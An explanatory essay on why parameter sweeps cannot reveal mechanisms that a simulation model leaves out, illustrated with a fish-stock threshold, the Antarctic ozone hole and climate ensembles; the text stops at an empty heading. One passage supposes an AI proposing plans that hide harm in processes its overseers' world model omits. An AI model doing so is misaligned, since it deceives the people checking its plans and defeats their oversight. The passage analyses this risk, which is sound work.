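# Simulation stress tests and the mechanisms their models leave out

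## What a parameter sweep varies and what it leaves fixed

A simulation model is a computer program that calculates, step by step, how something such as a river basin, an epidemic or a national economy changes over time. Governments and companies use these models to try out plans before acting on them. Many of the inputs are uncertain, since nobody knows the next decade's rainfall or how fast a city will grow. Analysts therefore run the model thousands of times with different numerical settings but the same equations, which is called a parameter sweep. When they are looking for the settings under which a plan fails, they call the exercise a stress test, a term from engineering and finance.

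A sweep can show that a reservoir runs dry if demand grows by 30%. But if the model tracks only water volume, no parameter setting will show an algal bloom that makes a full reservoir undrinkable. The bloom is an omitted mechanism, a causal process that acts in the world but is absent from the model.

### How analysts stress-test a plan

The method developed at RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, from arguments about combat simulations. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, distinguished models that can be checked by experiment from those that cannot. Digital wind tunnels can be checked, and they work very well. Most policy models cannot. An army, for example, cannot fight the same war repeatedly to find out which combat model was right. Bankes proposed exploratory modelling for these cases, in which analysts use runs to trace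 what follows from different assumptions instead of forecasting. On this view, a run is "a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself".

Robust decision making turns this into a procedure for choosing plans. Analysts start with a plan and a standard of success. They choose a model that links the plan to outcomes, list the inputs they are unsure of, and give each input a range. Each combination of values they draw from those ranges is a state of the world, a complete set of assumptions for testing the plan. They run the model for each state and mark the run as a success or a failure. Then they use a search algorithm to find a short description of the failures, repair the plan, and test it again. Because they want a plan that does acceptably across many states, they need not agree beforehand on how probable each one is.

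Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a study by Groves and Lempert of water supply on California's South Coast. Their model of urban demand had 16 uncertain inputs, including population growth and the cost of saving water. They drew 500 combinations of these inputs and compared 24 strategies over the years 2000 to 2030. Their base plan was the strategy that did best under the state water department's own projections. It counted as failing under any combination where its regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best strategy for that combination, was too high. An algorithm found two clusters of failures that could be described with only three of the 16 inputs. In one, demand grew slowly and the region had built too much supply; in the other, demand exceeded supply. The two clusters held 75% of all the failures, and a little over 60% of the runs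 in each were failures.

A water manager can use that result because it identifies three numbers to watch. But Groves and Lempert had kept the climate fixed for simplicity, so none of the runs could show the plan failing in a drier climate. Running 50,000 combinations instead of 500 would not have changed this, and neither would a better search method. *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty* (Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that search directly for the worst outcome instead of spreading runs evenly. But it defines a scenario as a set of values sampled from the model's parameter space, so a search for the worst scenario is still limited to that space.

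### Doubt about numbers and doubt about equations

A model's structure is the set of variables it contains and the equations or causal links that join them. Parametric uncertainty is doubt about the right parameter values within a given structure, while structural uncertainty is doubt about which structure is right. When the structure is wrong, some gap between the model and the world remains even at the best parameter values. Statisticians call this gap model discrepancy.

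Researchers in the field know well that a model's structure can be uncertain. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a condition where experts do not know or cannot agree on three things, listed in this order: the conceptual model of the system, the probabilities, and the value of the outcomes. Moallemi and colleagues also list model structure among the sources of uncertainty. But standard sampling tools are built to vary numbers, and varying the structure takes extra work.

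Some analysts vary the structure of a model as well as its parameters. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, Pruyt, Auping and colleagues, in *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, built a core model with switches that selected different versions of it, and swept the numbers as well. As of 4 November, their runs projected between 17,000 and 40,000 cases by the end of the year. They thought it crucial to have included uncertain social and psychological responses to the disease, and "superspreading" events, in which one patient infects many others. This goes well beyond a parameter sweep, but each switch selects a version that someone on the team had already thought of. A complete test would cover every plausible model, which Bankes concedes is impossible. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) therefore treats choosing a finite sample from an infinite set of models and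 cases as the central problem of the method.

### A fish stock under two models

A small example shows how much can hang on structure. Let N be the size of a fish stock, and let K = 100 be the size at which it would settle if nobody fished. Boats take a share h = 0.05 of the stock each year. Growth per head is the yearly rate at which the stock would grow without fishing, so the stock changes at the rate

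dN/dt = N × (growth per head − h).

Model A is the logistic model, a standard one in ecology, in which growth per head is r(1 − N/K), with r = 0.5. When there are fewer fish, each has more food, so growth per head is higher.

In model B, growth per head is 0.125(1 − N/K)(N/20 − 1). The extra factor, N/20 − 1, makes growth negative below N = 20, which could happen, for instance, if fish in a very thin stock seldom find mates. Ecologists call it an Allee effect when growth per head falls as a small population gets smaller. *A Logistic-Harvest Model with Allee Effect under Multiplicative Noise* (2020) explains that a strong Allee effect has a threshold that the population must exceed to grow.

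| Stock size N | Growth per head, model A | Growth per head, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 80 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 40 | 30.0% | 7.5% |
| 25 | 37.5% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 40.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 45.0% | −5.6% |

At N = K = 100 both growth curves have the same slope, so a small loss of fish speeds up growth by the same amount in each model. Under fishing, model A settles where 0.5(1 − N/100) = 0.05, which gives N = 90. Setting model B's growth equal to 0.05 gives N² − 120N + 2800 = 0, with solutions at about 88.3 and 31.7. The stock settles at the upper value. Below the lower value, the boats take more than growth replaces, so fishing has raised the tipping point from 20 to about 32. *Effect of Harvest on MTE Calculated by Single Step Process* (2019) gives the general formula. A survey with a 3% error could not distinguish a stock of 88 from one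 of 90.

Suppose that disease cuts the stock to N = 25. In model A, growth per head is then 37.5%, far above the 5% that the boats take, and the stock is back above 80 in about seven years. The analysts do not trust their values for r and K, so they sweep r from 0.3 to 0.7 and K from 80 to 120. The stock recovers in every run. Even in the least favourable case, r = 0.3 and K = 80, growth per head at N = 25 is about 21%. More runs over these ranges would give the same result, because in model A a stock of any size above zero recovers whenever r is greater than h, and every r in the sweep is at least six times h.

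In model B the same stock dies out. At N = 25 it grows by 2.3% a year before fishing, which removes 5%. Halting all fishing within about six years would still save it. After that the stock is below 20, the threshold under which it shrinks even without fishing. If the real stock followed model B, managers who had only model A would get their first warning from observing the stock, which one year after the shock would be 24 instead of the 34 that model A predicts.

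Using model A to find the most productive plan makes matters worse, because that plan destroys the stock in model B. In model A the steady catch is h × K(1 − h/r), which is largest at h = r/2 = 0.25, with the stock at 50 and a catch of 12.5 a year. In model B growth per head peaks at 10%, when N = 60. A share of 0.25 is therefore more than the stock can replace at any size, and it destroys the stock from any starting point, even without a shock. The cautious plan at h = 0.05 would have been safe in model B in ordinary years.

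Researchers disagree about how often real stocks behave like model B. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review that uses an equation of model B's form, calls the omission of this mechanism from standard maximum-yield calculations a primary driver of fishery collapse. That looks too strong as a general claim. *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts* covers 77 assessed stocks in the North Atlantic and Northeast Pacific, and most tended to grow faster as their numbers fell, as in model A, though also more erratically. Thresholds are still hard to rule out. *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod* reports a scarcity of data for estimating them, as one would expect when the evidence lies at stock sizes that fisheries try to avoid.

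Once a modeller has thought of the threshold, testing for it is easy. Growth per head can be written as r(1 − N/K)(N − m)/(K − m), where m is the threshold. With r = 0.5 and m = 20 this is exactly model B, and as m goes towards minus infinity it becomes model A. The uncertainty about the model's structure is now uncertainty about the value of m, so an ordinary sweep can find the failure. If m is swept from 0 to 30 with the other parameters fixed, the stock fails to recover from N = 25 whenever m is above about 13.5, which is more than half the range.

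### Why clean runs are no evidence about an omitted mechanism

Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that the real stock has a threshold like model B's. She then runs model A a thousand times and the stock recovers every time. By Bayes' rule, her new probability should be

If the prior probability of a threshold is 0.1, the probability that there is one after clean runs is 0.1 × P(clean runs if there is a threshold) / [0.1 × P(clean runs if there is a threshold) + 0.9 × P(clean runs if there is none)].

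Model A contains no threshold, so the program prints the same results whatever is true of the fish. The two conditional probabilities are therefore equal and cancel, and the answer is 0.1, even after a million runs.

Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that a simulation is a long argument from the assumptions in its program. It can yield knowledge of the world only so far as those assumptions already contain it, whereas an experimenter learns by interfering with the world and watching what happens. Random sampling does not change this. They estimate π/4, about 0.7854, by averaging a function over random points, and in one series get 0.816 with 100 points, 0.796 with 1,000 and 0.785 with 10,000. The extra points bring the estimate closer to a value that was fixed at the start. Extra runs of model A likewise improve the estimate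 of how often the plan fails in model A.

Simulations can surprise the people who write them, as Bankes stresses, and this is a large part of their value. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that a builder can always trace such a surprise back to something in the model. An experiment can also confound, by producing behaviour that existing theory cannot explain, as when people in economics laboratories persistently cooperated in games where theory predicted that they would not. A sweep may well uncover a collapse that nobody foresaw, if it results from known processes, already in the equations, acting together.

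The Bayesian argument assumes that, given what the analysts already know, whether the mechanism exists makes no difference to which model they build or which settings they use. This assumption can fail because modellers usually fit their parameters to records, and a real threshold leaves traces in records from years when the stock was low. At N = 40, growth per head is 30% in model A and 7.5% in model B, so if the threshold is real, model A would fit those records badly, and the misfit would be good evidence of a missing process. Records that cover only stock sizes from 80 to 100 would contain very little evidence of the threshold.

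The modellers' competence also affects the probability that a threshold exists. Suppose they would have noticed a real threshold half the time and would never have included a false one. Its absence from the model then lowers the probability from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The analyst can make this correction after reading the equations, before running the model, and clean runs won't change the probability any further.

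Clean runs are still useful. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of failing through processes in the model and, independently, a 10% chance of failing through one that is missing. The total risk is 28%. A thorough sweep, with repairs to the plan, might cut the 20% to 1%, and the total would fall to about 11%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the missing process, and further sweeping cannot reduce it. An analyst who concludes from a thousand clean runs that the plan is 99% safe is leaving out that risk.

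### Who knows of the missing mechanism

What people can do about an omitted mechanism depends on who, if anyone, knows of it.

Modellers often leave a mechanism out on purpose, as with the fixed climate in the California study. They may do so because including it would take too much computing, because the data are poor, or because they judge the effect to be small. Bankes warns of a systematic bias, because modellers tend to represent in detail what they can model well and ignore what they cannot. Omissions are fairly easy to fix, since a reviewer can ask what is missing and the modellers can add a switch or a number like m.

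Sometimes only the person proposing a plan knows about a mechanism the model leaves out. For example, a fleet owner may have noticed over the years that thin shoals fail to spawn. He proposes the 0.25 share, intending to sell his boats after a few good seasons. The managers test his plan in model A, where it gives the highest steady catch of any share, and they approve it. They would reject it if he told them about the spawning failures, as an honest owner would, but he has a reason to keep quiet.

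Sometimes nobody knows what a model has left out. Helgeson notes that the tables of decision theory, which set each possible act against each possible state of the world, assume that the decision maker has identified every contingency that matters. Some theorists have tried to represent an awareness that the list is incomplete, but knowing that something is missing isn't enough to identify it. Observation and experiment can reveal what is missing if the effect appears in time.

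The people who build and read the model can't tell a mechanism known only to the planner from one known to nobody. Both are unknown unknowns, omitted mechanisms that these people have not thought of, and neither shows up in any run. The difference matters when an AI system proposes a plan and people check it by simulating it in what AI safety researchers call a world model. A system that understands the world better than the model's builders may know of mechanisms that no human has considered. People could learn of them by asking, if the system answers honestly. If its aims differ from theirs, it is in the fleet owner's position and can choose a plan that does harm through a process their model omits.

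## The Antarctic ozone hole: a reaction missing from the models

By 1985, atmospheric chemists had spent about ten years calculating how industrial gases would thin the ozone layer, and some had run parameter sweeps with hundreds or thousands of settings. That year, three British scientists reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 30%. None of the models had shown such a loss, because none contained the reactions that caused it.

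### What the models contained

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. CFCs pass through the lower atmosphere unchanged, but ultraviolet light in the stratosphere breaks them up and frees their chlorine. Susan Solomon, in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (1999), sets out the two steps by which a chlorine atom then destroys ozone:

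Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle many times.

These are gas-phase reactions, which occur when gas molecules collide in open air. The step that frees the chlorine needs single oxygen atoms, which are much more common high in the stratosphere. At any moment, most of the chlorine from CFCs is in two compounds that don't destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which chemists call reservoirs. The share of chlorine in active form is largest near 40 km, so the models predicted the heaviest losses there. But most ozone lies between 10 and 30 km, so the calculated effect on the total was small, and these reactions gave no reason to expect unusual losses over Antarctica.

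The official projections of ozone loss changed considerably. In 1976 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of 7.5%, and it later raised this to 16.5%, with half due within 30 years (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). In 1982 the Academy projected a loss of 5–9% over a century (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014, *The Antarctic ozone hole*). By 1984 the widely accepted estimate was only 2–4% (Los Angeles Times, 1986, *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone*). A draft NASA report of January 1986 raised it to between 4.9% and 9.4%.

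These reports assumed somewhat different future emissions, but laboratories were also still revising the reaction rates. In 1976, a new measurement put one rate at more than ten times earlier values, which raised estimates of how much ozone chlorine would destroy in the lower stratosphere. Most later revisions lowered the estimates. The totals could also hide large changes that largely cancelled out. One scenario with a net loss of 2% combined a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere with a 10% gain lower down, where there is more ozone.

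According to a British government report, which Jacobs describes alongside the 16.5% figure, scientists understood so little that such estimates probably didn't mean much. In hindsight that caution was justified, though the report contained no clue to what the models were missing.

### What observers found in Antarctica

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published measurements showing a loss of ozone over Halley, a British Antarctic Survey station. Douglass and colleagues described the loss as unexpected in its size, date, place and season. The models implied that a fall of a few percent might become detectable in the twenty-first century. Ozone at Halley had begun to fall steeply in the mid-1970s, and by the 1990s the October total was less than half its 1960s value.

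Most of the ozone loss happens in September, between about 12 and 25 km, far below the altitude the models predicted. About half of the total ozone column disappears each spring. Satellite maps showed that the depleted area covered roughly the whole continent, and by 1992 it was about as large as North America.

The gas-phase models correctly predicted the effect of the process they included. Solomon reports that observers later measured an ozone loss of about 10% near 40 km, as predicted. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026) argues that today's satellites, had they existed then, could have detected human-caused loss in the upper stratosphere by the late 1950s.

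### The missing reactions, step by step

1. In the dark Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the pole and isolate the air inside them. At 20 km this air stays below −80 °C from mid-May to mid-October. That is cold enough for polar stratospheric clouds to form, even in very dry air. Their particles contain water and nitric acid.
2. On these particles the two reservoirs react with each other: HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂. In open air the same reaction is too slow to matter.
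3. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, and the largest of them fall out of the stratosphere. This takes away the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise turn active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.
4. When sunlight returns in late August, it splits Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. These attack ozone and become ClO.
5. Single oxygen atoms are scarce here, so ClO cannot release its chlorine in the way the old models assumed. Instead, two ClO molecules join to form Cl₂O₂. Sunlight breaks this up, both chlorine atoms go free, and they attack ozone again.

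Each round of the last two steps turns two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen. Ozone falls by 1–2% a day, and by early October almost none is left between 16 and 20 km. Later in the spring the air warms, the ring of winds breaks down and ozone flows in from outside. Arctic winters are usually milder and have fewer of these clouds, so the losses there are smaller.

The models lacked the main cycle that destroys the ozone, as well as the cloud reactions. Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, but the ozone-destroying cycle they relied on was too slow to explain so large a loss so early in the spring. Luisa and Mario Molina described the Cl₂O₂ cycle in 1987. It accounts for about 75% of the loss, and a cycle that involves both chlorine and bromine accounts for about 20%. If a modeller had added only the cloud reactions in 1980, the model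 would probably have shown a loss in the right place, but it would have been too small and come too late.

### Whether any setting would have shown the hole

Chemists had seriously tested how these models responded to changes in their reaction rates. In *Uncertainty propagation in a stratospheric model*, Stolarski, Butler and Rundel (1978) ran 2,000 cases, varying all 55 of their model's reaction rates. Only about ten of the rates made much difference. At two standard deviations, the ozone loss ranged from the central estimate divided by 2.86 to the central estimate multiplied by 1.81. For example, a central estimate of 10% would have a range of about 3.5% to 18%.

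In *Sensitivity of an atmospheric photochemistry model to chlorine perturbations*, Stolarski and Douglass (1986) found a mean ozone loss of 6.2% over more than 300 runs, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. They then kept only the runs that matched measured levels of three gases at 25 km. This filter was reasonable, but it lowered the mean loss to 3% and the standard deviation to 2.2 points. Their 1987 follow-up rejected settings that made ozone more than twice as sensitive to chlorine as the recommended rates did. That comparison used measurements from middle latitudes, where surface reactions have much less effect than in the Antarctic spring. Such measurements are weak evidence about Antarctic ozone loss, just as fish surveys from years of plenty are weak evidence about a threshold.

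Some model settings could have produced a large global ozone loss, but no plausible setting could have confined the loss to the Antarctic spring at 12 to 25 km. Observers found about 100 times as much ClO near 20 km over Antarctica in September as gas-phase theory predicted, while by the late 1980s chemists put the uncertainty in most of the major catalytic reactions at 10–30%. A modeller could have got more ClO by letting the two chlorine reservoirs react quickly in the gas phase, but laboratory experiments had found that reaction to be insignificant. It would also have freed chlorine worldwide instead of only where the clouds form.

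Comparing several models would not have helped either. In *Theory and Observations Model Simulations of the Period 1955-1985*, written for a 1988 ozone assessment, Isaksen, Eckman and colleagues ran four models from different research groups. The panel did not try to simulate the hole, so its runs give a fair picture of what gas-phase chemistry alone produces. For 1979 to 1985, the models mostly gave ozone losses of 1.5–2.5%, largely because solar activity was declining. Satellite data for roughly the same years showed a fall of more than 30% in the Antarctic spring.

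The four models did disagree about the effect of the nuclear tests of the early 1960s, which injected nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere. The calculated global ozone loss ranged from 1.3% in the Oslo model to almost 4.5% in the Cambridge model. The panel thought this was probably because the models moved air around differently. The spread therefore indicated uncertainty about air transport but not about surface reactions, because all four models took their reaction rates from the same gas-phase compilation. Groups of climate models can share errors in the same way.

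Isaksen and colleagues did recognise the difficulty. They called the completeness of the chemical mechanism perhaps the most important part of the chemical uncertainty.

### The satellite that had recorded the hole

According to a popular story, a NASA satellite had been recording the hole for years, but its software discarded the low values as errors, and NASA looked at the data again only after the British paper. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Gavin Schmidt (2017) admits that he repeatedly told this story before checking it.

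*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) is an account by two NASA scientists who worked on the data. The software estimated total ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer 1 mm thick at ground-level pressure.) The software flagged values below 180 as unreliable but did not delete them. The team processed the data for October 1983 in June 1984 by their account, or in August by Schmidt's, and noticed the many flagged values within hours. They soon ruled out a fault in the satellite.

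The satellite team then looked for a ground measurement to compare. The South Pole station had mistakenly reported about 300 units, a normal value and nearly twice the satellite's, because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Correct readings from the next spring matched the satellite's. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary to a conference planned for the following August, and Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

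Bhartia and McPeters have an obvious interest in this version, and Farman did not accept it. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, he recalled that the software had flagged some 70% of the October data and that "no-one was looking at it". Still, the conference summary is dated five months before his paper, so the NASA team must have found the low values independently. As in the popular story, the software had a lower limit based on past atmospheres, but the search for a second reliable measurement caused the longer delay.

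Such measurements existed by October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to NASA to report values of around 200 units at Halley and ask whether satellite data could confirm them. His letter reached a group that worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team. In 1984, a Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented low readings from Syowa station at a conference in Greece. Scientists recognised their significance only the following year, according to a timeline by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Schmidt blames poor communication between the groups more than excessive trust in software.

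### How two expeditions chose between explanations

Farman's group suspected CFCs, but other scientists proposed causes that had nothing to do with chlorine. Each explanation implied a different model structure. Modellers might have tuned any of these models to reproduce the fall in October ozone, so a closer fit to the ozone record would not have shown which explanation was right. The explanations differed in their implications for other things that scientists could measure.

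| Explanation | What it required | What scientists measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spring sunshine warms the polar air, which rises and draws up ozone-poor air from below | Upward motion in the lower stratosphere | Nitrous oxide and other tracers showed that the air was sinking |
| High solar activity around 1980 produced extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone | High nitrogen oxides, with greater losses higher up | Nitrogen oxides were unusually low, and the loss lay between 12 and 25 km |
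| Reactions on clouds free chlorine from its reservoirs | High ClO and low nitrogen oxides in the cold, cloudy layer | Both, in the same layer as the ozone loss |

In 1986 an expedition to McMurdo Station in Antarctica measured chlorine monoxide (ClO) from the ground and found about one part per billion near 20 km, a hundred times what gas-phase theory predicted. Separate measurements of chlorine dioxide also showed a hundredfold increase in active chlorine. In 1987 NASA flew research aircraft south from Chile into the isolated polar air. ClO rose steeply as the plane entered the cold region, where the air had also lost much of its water vapour and reactive nitrogen, as it would if cloud particles had formed and fallen out. This evidence persuaded most scientists that chlorine was the cause. Governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, that same year, while the cause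 was still in dispute.

### Whether anyone had thought of it earlier

Parts of the explanation were already known. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott described an iridescent cloud in his Antarctic diary in 1911, and in 1982 scientists published satellite observations of such clouds between 12 and 25 km, present from June to late September. Rowland's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)* cites a paper that he and H. Sato gave at a meeting in Germany in 1984, and their 1986 article on how chlorine nitrate reacts with water. This suggests he was already working on a reaction of this kind before the British paper appeared. But nobody had combined the clouds, the reservoirs and the spring sunlight into a prediction of heavy loss over Antarctica. In February 1986 Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that "the chemistry's not there" in the existing models.

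The best clue was John Noxon's 1978 report that nitrogen dioxide dropped abruptly towards the poles in winter, which gas-phase chemistry could not explain. Reviewers listed this "Noxon cliff" among the field's unsolved problems. The cliff came from the same cloud chemistry that later produced the hole, and Solomon thinks chemists might have predicted the hole if they had understood the cliff in the early 1980s.

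## One climate model run with many settings

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and water move between them. In the British model used for the best-known experiment of this kind, each box covered 3.75° of longitude and 2.5° of latitude, or about 420 by 280 km at the equator. Clouds are much smaller than that, so modellers estimate their combined effect in each box with formulas known as parameterisations. These contain numbers such as the humidity at which clouds form and the speed at which ice falls. No measurement gives the single fall speed that best represents all the ice in a box, whereas chemists could measure the reaction rates used in the ozone models in a laboratory.

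Climate scientists run a parameter sweep to find out how much these numbers matter, and call the set of runs a perturbed-parameter ensemble. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* that modellers could defend several formulas equally well for many processes. A sweep over one model doesn't sample that choice. Climate scientists can't try their formulas on many cases and keep the ones that work, as hurricane forecasters can, because they have only one future climate to predict and need the prediction before it arrives.

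### How modellers build the ensemble

*A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. The team used a version of CAM6, an American atmosphere model, and varied 34 settings that control clouds, convection, turbulence and airborne particles. Experts supplied the lowest and highest plausible values for each setting. The multiplier on the fall speed of ice, for instance, ranged from 0.2 to 5. The team drew 100 combinations spread evenly over these ranges and ran the model for three simulated years with each.

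A hundred runs are very few for 34 settings, and each run takes a lot of computing. Modellers therefore train an emulator, a fast statistical model that estimates what the full model would produce at untried settings. A common type is the Gaussian process, which in effect draws a smooth curve through the known results and gives a margin of error that widens away from them. Yang and colleagues trained a separate emulator for each observed quantity, using only the two settings that affected it most. They could then try a million combinations with very little computing.

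Observations then rule combinations out, in a procedure that statisticians call history matching. Suppose the emulator predicts a value μ with standard error s₁, and the instrument measured z with standard error s₂. The modellers keep the combination if

|z − μ| ≤ 2√(s₁² + s₂²).

If satellites measure 240 watts per square metre and the emulator predicts 236, the difference is 4. When both standard errors are 1, the limit is 2.8 and the modellers reject the combination of settings. When the emulator's standard error is 2.5, the limit is 5.4 and they keep the combination, although the prediction is no better. Survival therefore means only that the modellers have not yet been able to reject a combination. They run the full model at some of the surviving combinations, train new emulators on the results and repeat the process.

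### Two early ensembles

Early work concentrated on climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Murphy, Sexton, Barnett and colleagues (2004), in *Quantification of modelling uncertainties in a large ensemble of climate change simulations*, changed 29 settings one at a time. They assumed that the effect of changing several settings together would be the sum of the separate effects, with a simple allowance for interactions. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, gives their 5–95% range in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) as 1.9 to 5.3 °C if all versions of the model count equally. Giving more weight to versions that matched observations of the present climate raised the low end to 2.4 °C but left the high end almost unchanged, at 5.4 °C. Rougier (2004), in *Brief Communication Arising*, questioned some of the statistical choices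 behind these ranges.

The climateprediction.net experiment was much larger. Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005), in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*, sent a full climate model to members of the public, who ran it on their idle home computers. More than 90,000 people registered. The first analysis used 2,578 simulations that combined two or three values of each of six settings, all related to clouds and rain. Each simulation ran for 15 years to work out how much heat the ocean should carry, 15 years as a control and 15 years with doubled carbon dioxide.

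The team removed duplicates and unstable runs and averaged runs that differed only in their starting weather, which left 414 versions of the model. It then dropped six of these because they cooled when carbon dioxide doubled, a known fault of the simplified ocean. In the rest, climate sensitivity ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most values lay near 3.4 °C, the figure for the standard settings, but 4.2% were above 8 °C.

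Present-day observations could not rule out either end of the range. The team compared every version with measurements of temperature, pressure, rainfall and two kinds of heat flow from the surface, and each matched them at least as well as some leading models from other groups did.

Stainforth and colleagues also used the large ensemble to check the assumption that the effects of separate changes add up. They predicted sensitivity by adding the effects of single changes on the feedback parameter, which is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The predictions were systematically too low, and more than a fifth missed the simulated sensitivity by over two standard errors. Errors in the feedback parameter matter most when sensitivity is high, because sensitivity is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre, divided by that parameter.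 Lowering the parameter by 0.1 raises a sensitivity of 3.4 °C to about 3.7 °C, but raises one of 11.5 °C to nearly 17 °C.

### A wide range from a single structure

The range of climate sensitivities in the climateprediction.net ensemble was more than twice as wide as the range among the models in the IPCC's 2001 report. It is also much wider than the 1.5 to 6 °C that Williamson and colleagues give for the models of about 2019. So uncertainty about a few settings in one model can produce a wider range of sensitivities than the differences between whole models. Stainforth and colleagues were right to conclude that planners could not yet ignore high sensitivities just because no full climate model had shown them.

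But the width of the range depended on which settings the team chose. Without the runs that changed the entrainment coefficient, which controls how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds, no version exceeded 8 °C. The team called its choice of values "relatively arbitrary" and declined to turn the results into probabilities. It also warned that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty, so the true values could fall outside the ranges they supply.

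Every run treated the ocean as a single layer and fixed in advance the amount of heat that currents carried to each place in each season, so no combination of cloud settings could make a current weaken. A wide spread in global temperature can easily give the impression that an ensemble has covered the possibilities in general, even when every run leaves out a change like this.

Tim Palmer, who helped design the European weather centre's ensemble forecasts, thinks parameter sweeps are too narrow for a related reason. One of the formulas he worked on estimates how air flowing over mountains sets off waves that slow the wind. It relies on the simplest linear theory of waves, and changing its coefficients cannot add the nonlinear effects that the theory leaves out. In *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Palmer, 2018), he calls it "quite preposterous" to represent this kind of uncertainty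 by changing the coefficients alone. His view is compatible with the very wide range of sensitivities at climateprediction.net, since an ensemble can be too wide in one quantity and too narrow in another.

Palmer and his colleague Martin Miller instead added a random term to the combined output of all the parameterisations. This improved tropical forecasts by the equivalent of about four days. The random term is proportional to the combined output, so it is zero wherever that output is zero. It can represent errors in the strength of processes the model already contains, but it cannot introduce a new process.

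### Model discrepancy and the simple machine

When a model has the wrong structure, fitting it to data can give a wrong answer with great confidence. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to allow for this, which in its simplest form is

observation = model(x, settings) + discrepancy(x) + noise.

Here x stands for the conditions people can control or measure, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The noise is measurement error. The discrepancy is the gap that remains even at the right settings, and it can vary with x.

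Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, use an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work to show why the discrepancy term matters. The model calculates work as βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and omits friction. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as effort rises, so the machine delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

Suppose engineers measure the machine at efforts between 0.1 and 4 and fit β with no discrepancy term. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports that 11 measurements give an estimate of 0.562 with a standard error of 0.029, so the true value is three standard errors away. With 91 measurements, the estimate is 0.571 and the standard error is 0.012, so the true value is more than six standard errors away. With unlimited data, the estimate would settle at 0.565 and its standard error would fall to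 zero.

| Effort x | Actual work | Fitted model, 0.565x | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −9% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | −4% |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | +4% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | +13% |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | +74% |

Within the measured range, the fitted line is never off by more than 0.1, and O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see that the true relationship is curved. Outside that range, the error keeps growing. Sweeping β would not help the engineers much. If they varied it by three standard errors either side of 0.571, the predicted work at an effort of 20 would range from 10.7 to 12.1, but the machine would deliver 6.5.

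O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. He fitted a slightly wrong cooling formula to 91 measurements from the first unit of time. The fitted formula predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the true peak was 12.2 at time 2.2.

Adding a discrepancy term solves part of the problem. If the engineers represent it by a Gaussian process centred on zero, predictions between the measured points become accurate and improve with more data. The estimate of β becomes much less certain, as it should, but it still misses the true value. The data can't separate β from the discrepancy, because for any β, some discrepancy added to the model's output matches the observations exactly. With β = 0.5, for example, that discrepancy is the actual work minus 0.5x. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*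 (2026) notes that the analysts' initial assumptions about the discrepancy can therefore keep influencing the estimated settings however much data they collect.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after requiring the gap to be zero at zero effort and to become more negative as effort increased. Only an engineer who had thought of friction would have reason to add these constraints beforehand.

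### Why a correction may fail under a new policy

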